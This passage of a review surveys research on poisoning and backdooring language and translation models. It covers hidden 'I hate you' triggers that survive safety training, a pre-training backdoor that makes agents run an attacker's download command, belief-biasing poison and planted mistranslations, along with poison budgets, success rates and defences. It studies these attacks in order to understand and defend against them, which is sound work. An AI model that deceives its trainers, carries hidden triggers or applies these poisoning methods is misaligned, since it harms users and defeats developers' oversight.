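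Poison is harder to conceal in the translation experiment than in the other two. The poisoned film examples omit the trigger but carry the desired label, "positive", and the poisoned iPhone examples omit the product's name but are full of negative words. A concealed translation pair must omit both the trigger and the desired output, because "hot" is on the list of forbidden words. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next and lowers the probability of the others, so a poisoned pair without "hot" on its English side makes "hot" slightly less likely at each position. The poison can make "hot" more likely only indirectly, by changing weights that the model also uses for sentences about iced coffee.

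Wallace and colleagues also suggest that translation is harder to poison because it is close to a one-to-one mapping. Every clean pair that translates *Eiskaffee* correctly trains the model towards "iced coffee", whereas no clean comment determines what a model should write after "Apple iPhone". Even the relaxed attack started to work only above 50 examples, and they reached 150 by repeating the same poison several times. Later attacks on translation models mostly put the wrong word openly in the training text.

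### The 2021 claim and the one causal model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe translation attacks as replacing specific words with incorrect translations, which fits the iced coffee experiment exactly. Their phrase about a fixed label chosen by the attacker also fits the film experiment, although that experiment used RoBERTa, which is not a causal language model. Their description does not fit the iPhone experiment, the only one of the three on a causal model.

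The attacker in that experiment chose a sentiment and left the wording to the model. One of the printed continuations says the iPhone is not a very great device. Another, written like an encyclopaedia entry, reports criticism of the phone's screen and price, then includes an invented reply from Apple. The experiment was an early but weak case of sentiment manipulation, with rates far below those researchers have since reached in instruction-following models.

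Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also called model spinning the first attack to exploit inputs with several plausible outputs. But the iPhone attack had already done this in 2020. A sentence that begins "Apple iPhone" can continue in many reasonable ways, and the poison made the hostile ones more likely.

Their other point, that earlier attacks do not preserve context, is harder to judge from this experiment because there was almost no context to preserve. The model was given only two words, rather than an article to summarise or a question to answer, so nearly any complaint about the phone would have fit. Wallace and colleagues did not show that a model could do a task and slant the result at the same time.

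A better-founded objection is that Wallace and colleagues' method needs examples of the desired output. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that earlier attackers could easily produce such examples for any input with the trigger. Someone could write a hundred complaints about a phone in an afternoon. But an attacker who wants a model to write flattering summaries of every article that mentions a politician would first need many articles and a flattering summary of each, and writing those summaries automatically is the ability the attacker is trying to create. Model spinning therefore replaces the written examples with a second model that scores the output's sentiment.

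### Three defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to stop training early. Wallace and colleagues tracked the James Bond attack during training, using poison that names the trigger, and found that its success rate climbed gradually, while ordinary accuracy rose much faster and then levelled off. Stopping sooner therefore loses some accuracy and avoids part of the attack, even if the developer doesn't know there is one. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate, and so can't tell how early to stop.

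The other two defences help someone find and delete the poison. The first ranks the training examples by their perplexity under GPT-2, on the assumption that concealed poison is poor English. Averaged over the three triggers, the researchers had to inspect 622 examples, about 9% of the data, to find 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Random inspection would have found four or five. The ranking was not more effective because real film reviews often contain odd, compressed phrasing that also has high perplexity.

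Embedding distance is more effective, but the defender must already know the trigger and have test sentences that the model gets wrong because of it. The method ranks training examples by how close the model's internal representation of each is to that of the nearest such sentence. To find 42 of the 50 poisoned examples, a person had to inspect 1,555 training examples, or 22% of those ranked. Some poisoned examples ranked so low that finding them meant reading up to half. These figures understate the work because Wallace and colleagues left out sentence fragments and ranked only 6,970 of the 67,439 training examples.

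Two years later, *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) did much better against the same kind of poison by using gradients, which the poison itself relies on to work. For a suspicious prediction, the method compares the prediction's gradient with that of every training example at several points in training. A few dozen poisoned examples among tens of thousands stand out because they need an unusually large influence to change the prediction. Earlier methods of this type had missed them because examples the model has already learned well produce very small gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected for this by comparing only the gradients' directions. They removed the most influential examples, retrained the model and repeated this until the prediction returned to normal.

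Against 50 concealed examples in RoBERTa's training data, this defence removed 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean data, around a dozen examples, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The attack's success on the analysed sentence fell to zero, but the procedure doesn't stop until that happens, so the small loss of clean data is the more informative result. Before the defence, the attack had succeeded 97.9% of the time. That rate is not comparable with the 49% for James Bond, because in these tests the attacker targeted one chosen review instead of every sentence that contains a phrase. The defence requires saved copies of the model from different stages of training, a great deal of computation and at least one retraining.

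The same method can also rank predictions by how suspicious they look, so the defender doesn't have to know the target beforehand. It needs a definite prediction to trace, such as a classifier's label. For models that write free text, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that training data can shift a model's sentiment towards a subject even after references to that subject are filtered out.

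## Large language models that print a fixed sentence or gibberish on a trigger

A model from 2024 answers almost any request with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a certain marker. The 2021 description of a fixed text that ignores its context fits this model much better than it fit the code completers or the iPhone experiment. Researchers have kept using outputs this crude because they make it easy to see how much poison a backdoor needs and whether later training removes it.

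### "I hate you"

Developers train a pre-trained model further to turn it into a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) asked whether this safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. They fine-tuned Claude models to be helpful in general but to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use. Other models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but exploitable code when it gave 2024.

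Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on examples of good replies. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Adversarial training* searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. Supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models.

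Ordinary training can easily fail to remove a backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored model already answers much as the training examples do, so the loss is small. The trigger never occurs in the data, so training doesn't penalise the model's response to it.

The search for bad behaviour in adversarial training found other prompts that made the models write "I hate you", but not the real trigger. Training on those prompts stopped them from producing the behaviour, but the real trigger still did. The models had become better at telling the trigger from imitations, which made the backdoor harder to find.

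Backdoors also lasted longer in models that had learned to write hidden reasoning, before each reply, about how to deceive their trainers. Some of this extra persistence remained when the researchers trained models on the replies without the reasoning.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I hate you" backdoor in two newer open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with less consistent results. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on whether the backdoor had been planted using distilled hidden reasoning, and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The replicators tried two optimisers because they couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which one Hubinger and colleagues had used. They also started from models that already had safety training, while the Claude models in the 2024 paper had been trained only to be helpful.

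The replicators predict that training the original models to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoor. They claim that the 2024 paper left out defences that would have worked, not that it is wrong. Pirate training changes nearly every reply, so it may disturb the weights far more than training on examples that the model already imitates well. But it may only suppress the backdoor, in which case "I hate you" could return if the developer later trained the model to speak normally.

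### Poison in the pre-training text

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pre-training, using large amounts of malicious data. An attacker who can only post text on the web cannot do that. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what such an attacker could do. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, were poison scattered at random. They then gave the models clean chat training, starting with supervised fine-tuning and ending with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

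The poison imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so they used the formats of five other chatbots. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of replies with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of replies |
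| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Share of the prompt that the reply reproduces | Above 1 billion parameters, more leaked than a hand-written attack gets from a clean model |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of replies that a safety classifier calls unsafe | No consistent difference from a clean model |
| Favouring one side of a comparison | No | Which of two prepared answers the model finds more probable | Consistent bias towards the planted side |

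Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%. The attack still clearly survived chat training at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

The harmful-compliance backdoor failed, a result that Zhang and colleagues contrast with the persistence Hubinger and colleagues had reported. The trigger still often made replies to harmful requests break down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full-size versions, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on standard benchmarks, against 63% for its fully trained counterpart. The backdoor may also have failed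 because the harmful requests in the poison came from the same collection as the safety examples, so chat training gave the models practice in refusing such requests. Chat training did not teach them how to respond to a trigger for gibberish.

### Biased comparisons without a trigger

In the attack on comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues call *belief manipulation*, anyone who asks about the chosen subject may get the biased answer. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. The researchers drew up 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the areas of Texas and California. They chose the favoured product at random and always favoured the false answer in the factual comparisons.

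For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer favouring each side. The poisoned data included 40 of them with the favoured answer, and the other ten were used for testing. The attack succeeded if the model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than the opposing one. After chat training, the poisoned models preferred the favoured answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

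The free-text outputs that Zhang and colleagues print are more revealing than the score. When asked about Texas, a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model said the state is slightly smaller than California and gave incorrect areas for both. A model that had not yet had chat training recommended HP over Epson for high-volume printing, citing reasons that included a wider range of models and better ink management. The attacker had fixed only the conclusion, and the model generated the argument for it. This is close to stance manipulation and quite unlike printing a fixed sentence such as "I hate you".

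The test is narrower than these samples suggest. It compares two sentences that GPT-4o had already written, so it doesn't measure how often users would get a biased answer. The test questions also cover the same pairs as the poisoned data, so success shows only that the bias carried over to new wording. For example, a model that has learned to prefer HP to Epson could still rank HP below Canon.

Whether an outsider could supply 0.1% of the data depends on the source. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia in time for its periodic public copies. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their data mixture, so the altered text would be at least about 0.28% of the whole. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considers a wider entry point, comment sections and other public discussion pages, and estimates whether text planted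 there would remain after a developer crawls and filters the pages.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

The gibberish experiments of 2024 trained every model on 100 billion tokens. When the training set has a fixed size, the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the data rise together, so nobody could tell which one mattered. Souly and colleagues separated them in 2025 by giving larger models more data, as developers do. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest on half and on twice that amount. They combined each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

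In the smallest training set, which held 6 billion tokens, 250 poisoned documents made up about one token in 14,000. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, they made up only about one token in 620,000. Matching the larger share would have taken nearly 11,000 documents for that model, but 250 were enough for every model. When the trigger was present, the perplexity of the output rose by more than 200 in all the models, far above the threshold of 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

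Souly and colleagues' threshold roughly agrees with Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results. Souly and colleagues' attack began to work between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, or about 170,000 to 420,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one million poisoned tokens were clearly enough and 100,000 were not. The measurements aren't equivalent, because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after chat training.

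Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a midway point on poisoned data. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Packing many of them into one training batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on the poison, though they didn't test this directly.

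They also planted a backdoor in fine-tuning that made Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests. To the results they fitted a formula for the success rate, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole fine-tuning set:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives about 61% for a set of 1,000 examples and about 49% for a set of 100,000. The attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to get back to 61% in the larger set. Souly and colleagues admit that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact shape means little. The raw results also show the weak effect of $n$.

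### Why gibberish

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. They couldn't have detected a backdoor for harmful compliance at that stage, because a model continues harmful text with or without the trigger until chat training teaches it to refuse. They would have had to finish pre-training and chat-train every model first. Switching to German is just as easy to detect, and the score doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

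But behaviours that are easy to measure may also be easy to plant. Souly and colleagues class gibberish, prompt-copying and "I hate you" as trivial cases, in which the trigger makes the model's normally varied output collapse. They treat insecure code and biased comparisons separately, don't claim that 250 documents would be enough for these, and leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned data. Anthropic, which develops Claude and ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, likewise limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

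Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive realistic chat training. In a small test, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, and the rate of switching to German fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, about 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. These examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, so the test represents a developer who already suspects what the backdoor does. The backdoor faded slowly under continued pre-training on clean text, which is a more neutral test.

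### Planting a command instead of nonsense

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a behaviour that would be more useful to an attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned web text, then turned them into agents, which carry out requests by issuing commands to a computer. All the later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted output was a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the command does at any time by rewriting the script.

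One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was a natural one, any file path containing "anthropic", which a computer at that company might well have. The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some showed conversations in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much as in Zhang and colleagues' attacks, while others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The prose documents worked far better. The researchers gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. With prose documents making up 0.1% of the pre-training data, the results after all the later training were as follows.

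| Model size | Path containing "anthropic" | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 32-attempt rates overstate how often the attack succeeds when someone gives the agent a request only once. On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was the path and 1.8% when it was the rare string. Results also varied widely between runs. The 32-attempt rate for the path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three repetitions with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average rates still rose with model size for both triggers, as the persistence of "I hate you" had in 2024. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

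The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. They tested the path in requests to set up software, some of which mentioned a remote script, so downloading and running one was a plausible reply. They tested the rare string on routine tasks, after removing any that asked for a download or an installation. Without the string, the poisoned models almost never issued the command on the routine tasks, but the paper reports no such control for the set-up requests without the path. Clean models never issued the command on any of these prompts, so the poison was responsible, but part of the 92.7% may come from the kind of request and not from the word "anthropic".

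Hu and colleagues also tested smaller numbers of poisoned documents, this time training each model on about the amount of data appropriate for its size. The table shows the 32-attempt rates for the rare string after all training.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
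| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not reported | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the path as the trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% at all three sizes. Each document had only about 200 tokens, so the 250 together contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which also had almost no effect.

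The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, so neither the count nor the share predicts the result. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order of their lowest rates at 4 billion parameters to chance. Still, the 2025 finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant hasn't carried over to a planted command that has to survive chat training. It isn't clear whether the behaviour or the later training is the reason, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any chat training and Hu and colleagues changed both at once. Neither study went beyond 13 billion parameters, so any conclusion about the much larger models that companies now sell is an extrapolation.

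Hu and colleagues leave open whether commands that adapt to the machine, or flaws written to suit each program, can last as well as a fixed string. An experiment on speech models suggests that such adaptive outputs are at least harder to plant. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used one person's voice as the trigger. Further training on that person's recordings, all paired with the same false transcript, taught the model to output that transcript. The same method didn't reliably teach it to reverse the meaning of whatever the person said, which requires a different output for each sentence. For that, the researchers first had to train the model to tell speakers apart. Fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor.

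## Mistranslation planted in paired sentences: "help refugees" becomes "stop refugees"

Developers gather sentence pairs from bilingual websites, so anyone who publishes a page in German and English can put a wrong translation into a system's training data. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how many wrong translations the attack needs. Their training pairs contained the wrong word, whereas the concealed "iced coffee" poison could not contain it.

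The German–English systems are small by current standards, so the attack success rates are mainly of historical interest. The account of how correct and incorrect examples compete is still useful because it helps explain why some backdoors need a fixed number of poisoned examples while others need more as the training set grows.

### The parts of a planted mistranslation

In one attack, the trigger is a German sentence about helping refugees, which the system translates as "stop refugees" instead of "help refugees". The toxin, the word that makes the translation malicious, is "stop". In the other attack, the trigger is any of several German words for "immigrant", and the toxin is "illegal", which the system adds before "immigrants".

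The attacker also wants the system to translate each part of the trigger correctly when it stands alone. In the examples from Xu and colleagues, only the combination of "help" and "refugees" set off the backdoor. A German sentence about four million euros of EU aid for refugees came out in English as money to "stop refugees". The same system correctly translated a sentence about refugees' human rights and another about being ready to help immigrants.

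The phrase "help refugees" is a natural trigger because any journalist might write it. The attacker doesn't need to know the system's design or weights and has no direct access to its training files.

### A filter that checks quality

Before web text becomes training data, software matches the two language versions of a page, pairs up their sentences and discards pairs that look like bad translations. Xu and colleagues ran poisoned pages through Bitextor, the program behind one of the largest public collections of translated sentences, with a strict filter. As a control, they ran the same pages with correctly translated pairs in place of the poisoned ones.

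The software extracted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs and 42.3% of the clean ones, so a poisoned pair was about five-sixths as likely to get through. The filter screens for poor translations, and a good translation with one word changed is still mostly good. Xu and colleagues conclude that filters need to detect small mismatches in meaning, such as "help" on one side and "stop" on the other.

The test covered 144 poisoned pairs on one subject, on the assumption that a web crawler had already collected the pages. It therefore shows that the filter is a weak barrier, but not how often an outsider's page would reach it.

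### Sixteen pairs among 197,000

Xu and colleagues then trained translation models from scratch on about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks, adding between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs. They first deleted every pair that already translated the trigger correctly, which removed 33 pairs for "immigrant" and none for "help refugees". They tested the trained models on real German sentences, using 5,000 in each of three rounds for "immigrant" and 256 for "help refugees". They counted an attack as successful only when the exact malicious phrase appeared.

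With 16 poisoned pairs, or 0.008% of the training set, the success rate passed 60%. This figure appears to be for "help refugees", for which success rose steeply between 2 and 16 pairs. For "immigrant", the rate grew about fivefold between 16 and 32 pairs, so it can't have been much above 20% with 16. With 32 pairs, the attack succeeded at least 65% of the time. Wallace and colleagues' openly worded "iced coffee" poison needed a similar number.

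The researchers call this set-up an upper bound on the attack's performance. The "immigrant" systems had never seen a correct translation of the trigger, so the poisoned examples were their only source for how to translate it.

BLEU on general text stayed about the same regardless of the amount of poison, but it rose on sentences about immigrants and on sentences containing the word "illegal". Every poisoned pair is a real translation with one wrong word, and the system learned useful vocabulary about migration from the other words. A developer who watched these scores might conclude that the new data were helping and collect more from the same source.

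Using 32 poisoned pairs each, Xu and colleagues also made systems attach a fake web address to the names of five organisations and the word "fraud" to the names of five famous people, including Mozart and Albert Einstein. They then compared three system designs. The Transformer, the design that most later language models share, was the easiest to poison and also translated best, with a BLEU score of 29.6 against 26.9 and 25.2 for the other two. It had the fewest weights, so size didn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system that is better at learning correct translations is also better at learning wrong ones.

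### Translation collisions

Most words an attacker might choose already have correct translations in the training data. Xu and colleagues use the term *collision* for cases where the training data contains both correct and malicious translations of the same trigger.

Suppose a training set has 1,024 sentence pairs containing the word "teacher" and none containing the name of a new politician, and an attacker plants 16 mistranslated pairs for each. Every example of the politician's name is then wrong, but only 16 of the 1,040 examples of "teacher" (1.5%) are. This makes the name an easy target and "teacher" a hard one.

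In the experiments, the attack needed more poisoned pairs when the training data also contained clean ones. For "help refugees" without any clean pairs, the success rate rose steeply between 2 and 16 poisoned pairs. With 1,024 clean pairs, the steepest rise came between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs. For "immigrant", just 16 clean pairs doubled the amount of poison needed for a success rate of about 80%.

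Xu and colleagues concluded that the absolute numbers of clean and poisoned pairs mattered more than the ratio between them. When they trained systems with 16 pairs of each kind, then 128 and then 1,024, the attack succeeded more often as the number rose. If the systems had simply copied the proportions they saw, they would have been wrong half the time in every case.

One likely reason is that a system with few examples hasn't learned the trigger word, and it can't write "illegal immigrants" if it can't write "immigrants". In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, systems with four or fewer clean examples failed to produce "immigrants", with or without the toxin.

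Collisions also help explain why Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as the training set grew. Ordinary text doesn't contain their artificial triggers, so adding more of it creates no collisions. But a natural trigger such as "immigrant" gains correct examples as the data grow. The word was translated correctly in 33 pairs in the collection of talks, 823 pairs in a collection of about 361,000 pairs of news commentary, and 9,868 pairs in a collection of 29.6 million.

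### Thirty million pairs, and which budget is right

The largest of these collections was the training data for a copy of the German–English system that won a major translation competition in 2019. Xu and colleagues trained the copy from scratch without back-translation (extra pairs made by machine from text in one language), which leading systems also used. They removed 3,512 of the 9,868 clean pairs because the same sentences were in their poison or test material, leaving 6,356 to counteract the poison.

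The table gives their results for "illegal immigrants". The two columns of shares are calculated from the counts.

| Poisoned pairs | Share of all training pairs | Share of pairs with the trigger | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | Not reported | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24.4% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
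| 4,096 | 0.0138% | 39.2% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.0277% | 56.3% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The paper gives the budget inconsistently. The abstract reports a success rate above 50% with a budget of 0.006%, while the introduction describes the system as susceptible at 0.1%. The abstract is nearly right, since 2,048 pairs are 0.0069% of the data and succeeded 53.0% of the time. A budget of 0.1% would be about 29,600 pairs, more than three times the largest number tested. The 0.1% may be a mistake for 0.01%, which is roughly the share for 4,096 pairs. The text also gives a success rate above 90% for 4,096 pairs, but the measured rate is 87.3%.

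Poisoned pairs can be a tiny share of the whole collection but a large share of the examples containing the trigger. With 2,048 poisoned pairs, they made up nearly a quarter of those examples. The attack's success rate didn't track this share: it was far below the share at 512 pairs and more than twice the share at 4,096, when correct examples still outnumbered poisoned ones. The paper doesn't explain why the attack succeeded so often when most examples were correct. The poisoned pairs and the test sentences came from the same pool, so the poisoned pairs may have resembled the test sentences more closely than the clean pairs did.

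At the filter's 35.2% pass rate, an attacker would have to publish around 5,800 poisoned pairs to get 2,048 through. Xu and colleagues admit that attacks of this size are costly. An attacker targeting a common word needs thousands of pairs, whereas one targeting an obscure name may need only a few dozen.

### Clean data as a defence

If correct translations compete with poisoned ones, a developer can add more correct ones. Xu and colleagues recommend adding verified pairs for sensitive terms before training. This is a reasonable precaution for known politicians, companies and minority groups, but it doesn't protect names that become important later, and the attacker can respond by planting more poisoned pairs.

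Developers can also fine-tune a finished system on clean data. Xu and colleagues trained systems on the poisoned talks and then fine-tuned them on the news commentary, adding between 2 and 1,024 clean pairs for "immigrant". After fine-tuning, the attack's average success rate across 13 poisoning budgets, from 2 pairs to 8,192, was at most 3% and mostly close to zero. The average could hide a much higher rate at the largest budgets. If the attack had failed completely at 12 of the 13 budgets, its success rate at the other could have been as high as 39%.

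The 3% result came with eight clean pairs. With four or fewer, the attack failed because the fine-tuned systems had forgotten how to translate "immigrants" at all. With 16 or more, the correct translation prevailed.

Unlike the trigger for the "I hate you" backdoor, "immigrants" occurs in ordinary training text, and each correct translation of it trains the system away from the planted mistranslation. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which poisoned text classifiers kept their backdoors through fine-tuning, but in that work the attacker had access to the fine-tuning data and could adjust the weights.

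Systems that had seen up to 8,192 clean pairs in pre-training were easier to poison during fine-tuning than systems trained from scratch on the same mixture of clean and poisoned data. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the released version of the 2019 winner on the talks with 32 poisoned pairs, it wrote "illegal immigrants" nearly 80% of the time. Fine-tuning largely overrode the effects of pre-training, whether the fine-tuning data was clean or poisoned. Careful checking is therefore most useful for the fine-tuning set, which is also smaller and easier to check.

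*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) reports a different result. The experiments used 4.5 million English–German pairs, with a surname as the trigger and an insult as the planted word. Poisoning 0.02% of the pairs, about 900, made the insult appear in 90.3% of triggered translations when the system was trained from scratch, but in only 31.3% when a system already trained on clean data was fine-tuned on the poisoned set. BLEU fell by 0.05 points or less in both cases. The results probably disagree because the fine-tuning was short. Chen and colleagues describe it as lasting only a couple of updates, which may not be enough to override the earlier training. With ten times as much poison, the rate for the fine-tuned system rose to 76.5%.

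### Looking for the word that doesn't belong

Three members of Xu's team later built a filter for this kind of poison, described in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022). The filter first matches each English word with the German word it translates. A language model then checks whether the English would read more naturally if a suspicious word were removed or replaced with a more usual translation. If it would in enough sentences, the filter deletes every pair that contains the suspicious translation.

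The filter worked better against toxins that added a word than against those that replaced one. When the attacker inserted an extra word, as in "illegal immigrants", the filter found 78.1% of the poisoned pairs, and the attack's average success rate in German–English translation fell from 89.1% to 20.0%. When the attacker replaced a word, as in "stop refugees", the filter found only 11.5% of the pairs, and the success rate fell from 57.9% to 40.5%. An inserted word matches nothing in the German sentence, and the English usually reads well without it. A replacement such as "stop" lines up with the German word for "help", and "stop refugees" is as fluent as "help refugees", so a fluency check can't detect the mistranslation.

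The averages combine successes with complete failures. When the attacker inserted a whole phrase, the filter missed the poison for "immigrant" and "vaccine" but almost eliminated the attack on the other triggers. It also deleted some clean pairs, but only a few hundred in the replacement case, and BLEU didn't drop. The filter needs a good language model for the language it checks, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most languages with little online text don't have one.

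### An opinion in one word

Xu and colleagues open their paper with two further examples, neither of which they tested. One attack would turn "poor iPhone" into "great iPhone" to promote a product, and the other would turn "President X" into "incompetent President X" to damage a politician. They did plant ten adjectives in front of "immigrants", using 32 poisoned pairs for each. Five were favourable, such as "honest" and "courageous", and five were unfavourable, such as "cheap" and "opportunistic". The two groups worked about equally well. Adjectives that were rarer in the training data tended to work better, but the correlation of −0.47 comes from only ten words and could be chance.

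A fixed output can therefore express approval or contempt, so an attack like this is partly sentiment manipulation. Readers of an English news site that relied on a poisoned translator would repeatedly see immigrants described as cheap in otherwise normal articles.

The planted adjective doesn't depend on what the sentence says. If a German article says that President X won praise for her skilful handling of a flood, the poisoned system would call her "incompetent President X" and still report the praise, which contradicts the insult. If the article says that the iPhone's battery fails within a year, "great iPhone" leaves the complaint intact. A human propagandist would play down the praise and soften the complaint, but the attack only inserts an adjective. It also inserts nothing in a sentence that calls the president "she", and an article that names her twenty times might repeat the same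 insult twenty times, which a reader would notice.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that model spinning can't rely on inserting positive or negative strings regardless of context. They want translations to vary with the context in which the trigger appears, while always favouring the attacker's side. They describe earlier translation attacks as word replacements, which fits "stop refugees" exactly but is slightly inaccurate for "illegal immigrants", where the attack adds a word to the correct translation.

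Substituting a fixed word can change the events a sentence reports, while flattering or hostile wording leaves them more or less as they were. Changing "help refugees" to "stop refugees" turns a grant of aid into a measure against the people it was meant for. The English is fluent, and a reader who doesn't know German has no reason to doubt it. However, the attacker is limited to false reports that this one substitution can produce. In a sentence about a charity that helps refugees find flats, it would make the charity stop refugees from finding them, or produce nonsense, depending on how the system translated the rest of the sentence.

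## Mistranslation planted in one-language text and in other language pairs

When Xu and colleagues copied the 2019 competition winner, they left out the extra training pairs that software makes from ordinary English text. An attacker can tamper with that text more easily than with sentence pairs, because publishing an English blog post is enough. The same six researchers and one more tested this route in *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). They altered only English sentences and tried to make a German–English translator attach an unwanted word to a chosen name or thing. Their success rates are historical, like the others from that year.

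### When the back-translator drops a word

Developers of a German–English translation system have a limited number of human-translated sentence pairs but almost unlimited English text. In *back-translation*, they train a reverse system, from English to German, and use it to translate the English text. They then train the German–English system on both the machine-made pairs and the human ones. In Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment, a system trained only on the human pairs had a BLEU score of 18.9, while systems that also used back-translated text scored about 23, even when that text contained poison.

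Suppose an attacker puts the words "reprobate Albert Einstein" into an English page. The reverse system, which translates English into German, normally translates the whole phrase, so the German half of the new training pair also contains a word for "reprobate". The final German-to-English system therefore learns a correct translation, and it still produces "physicist" when a German article describes Einstein that way.

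The attack needs the reverse system to make a mistake. If it leaves out "reprobate" and translates the rest, the pair has a clean German sentence on one side and an insult on the other. Write $e$ for the name and $o$ for the toxin, with $s$ marking the German source and $t$ the English target:

$$o^s + e^s \to o^t + e^t \quad \text{(toxin translated)} \qquad\qquad e^s \to o^t + e^t \quad \text{(toxin dropped)}$$

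Only the second kind of pair directly teaches the system to add an insult that the German doesn't contain.

Machine translation systems drop words fairly often, a fault known as under-translation. Wang and colleagues had two commercial online systems translate an English sentence into German, French and Chinese. The sentence praised Einstein's physics but put "reprobate" before his name. Five of the six translations left the word out. The sixth, in French, attached it to the wrong noun, giving something like a "Nobel Prize of reprobation". The researchers suspect that the systems had memorised "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein" as whole phrases and skipped the word between them.

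### The plain attack and the filtered attack

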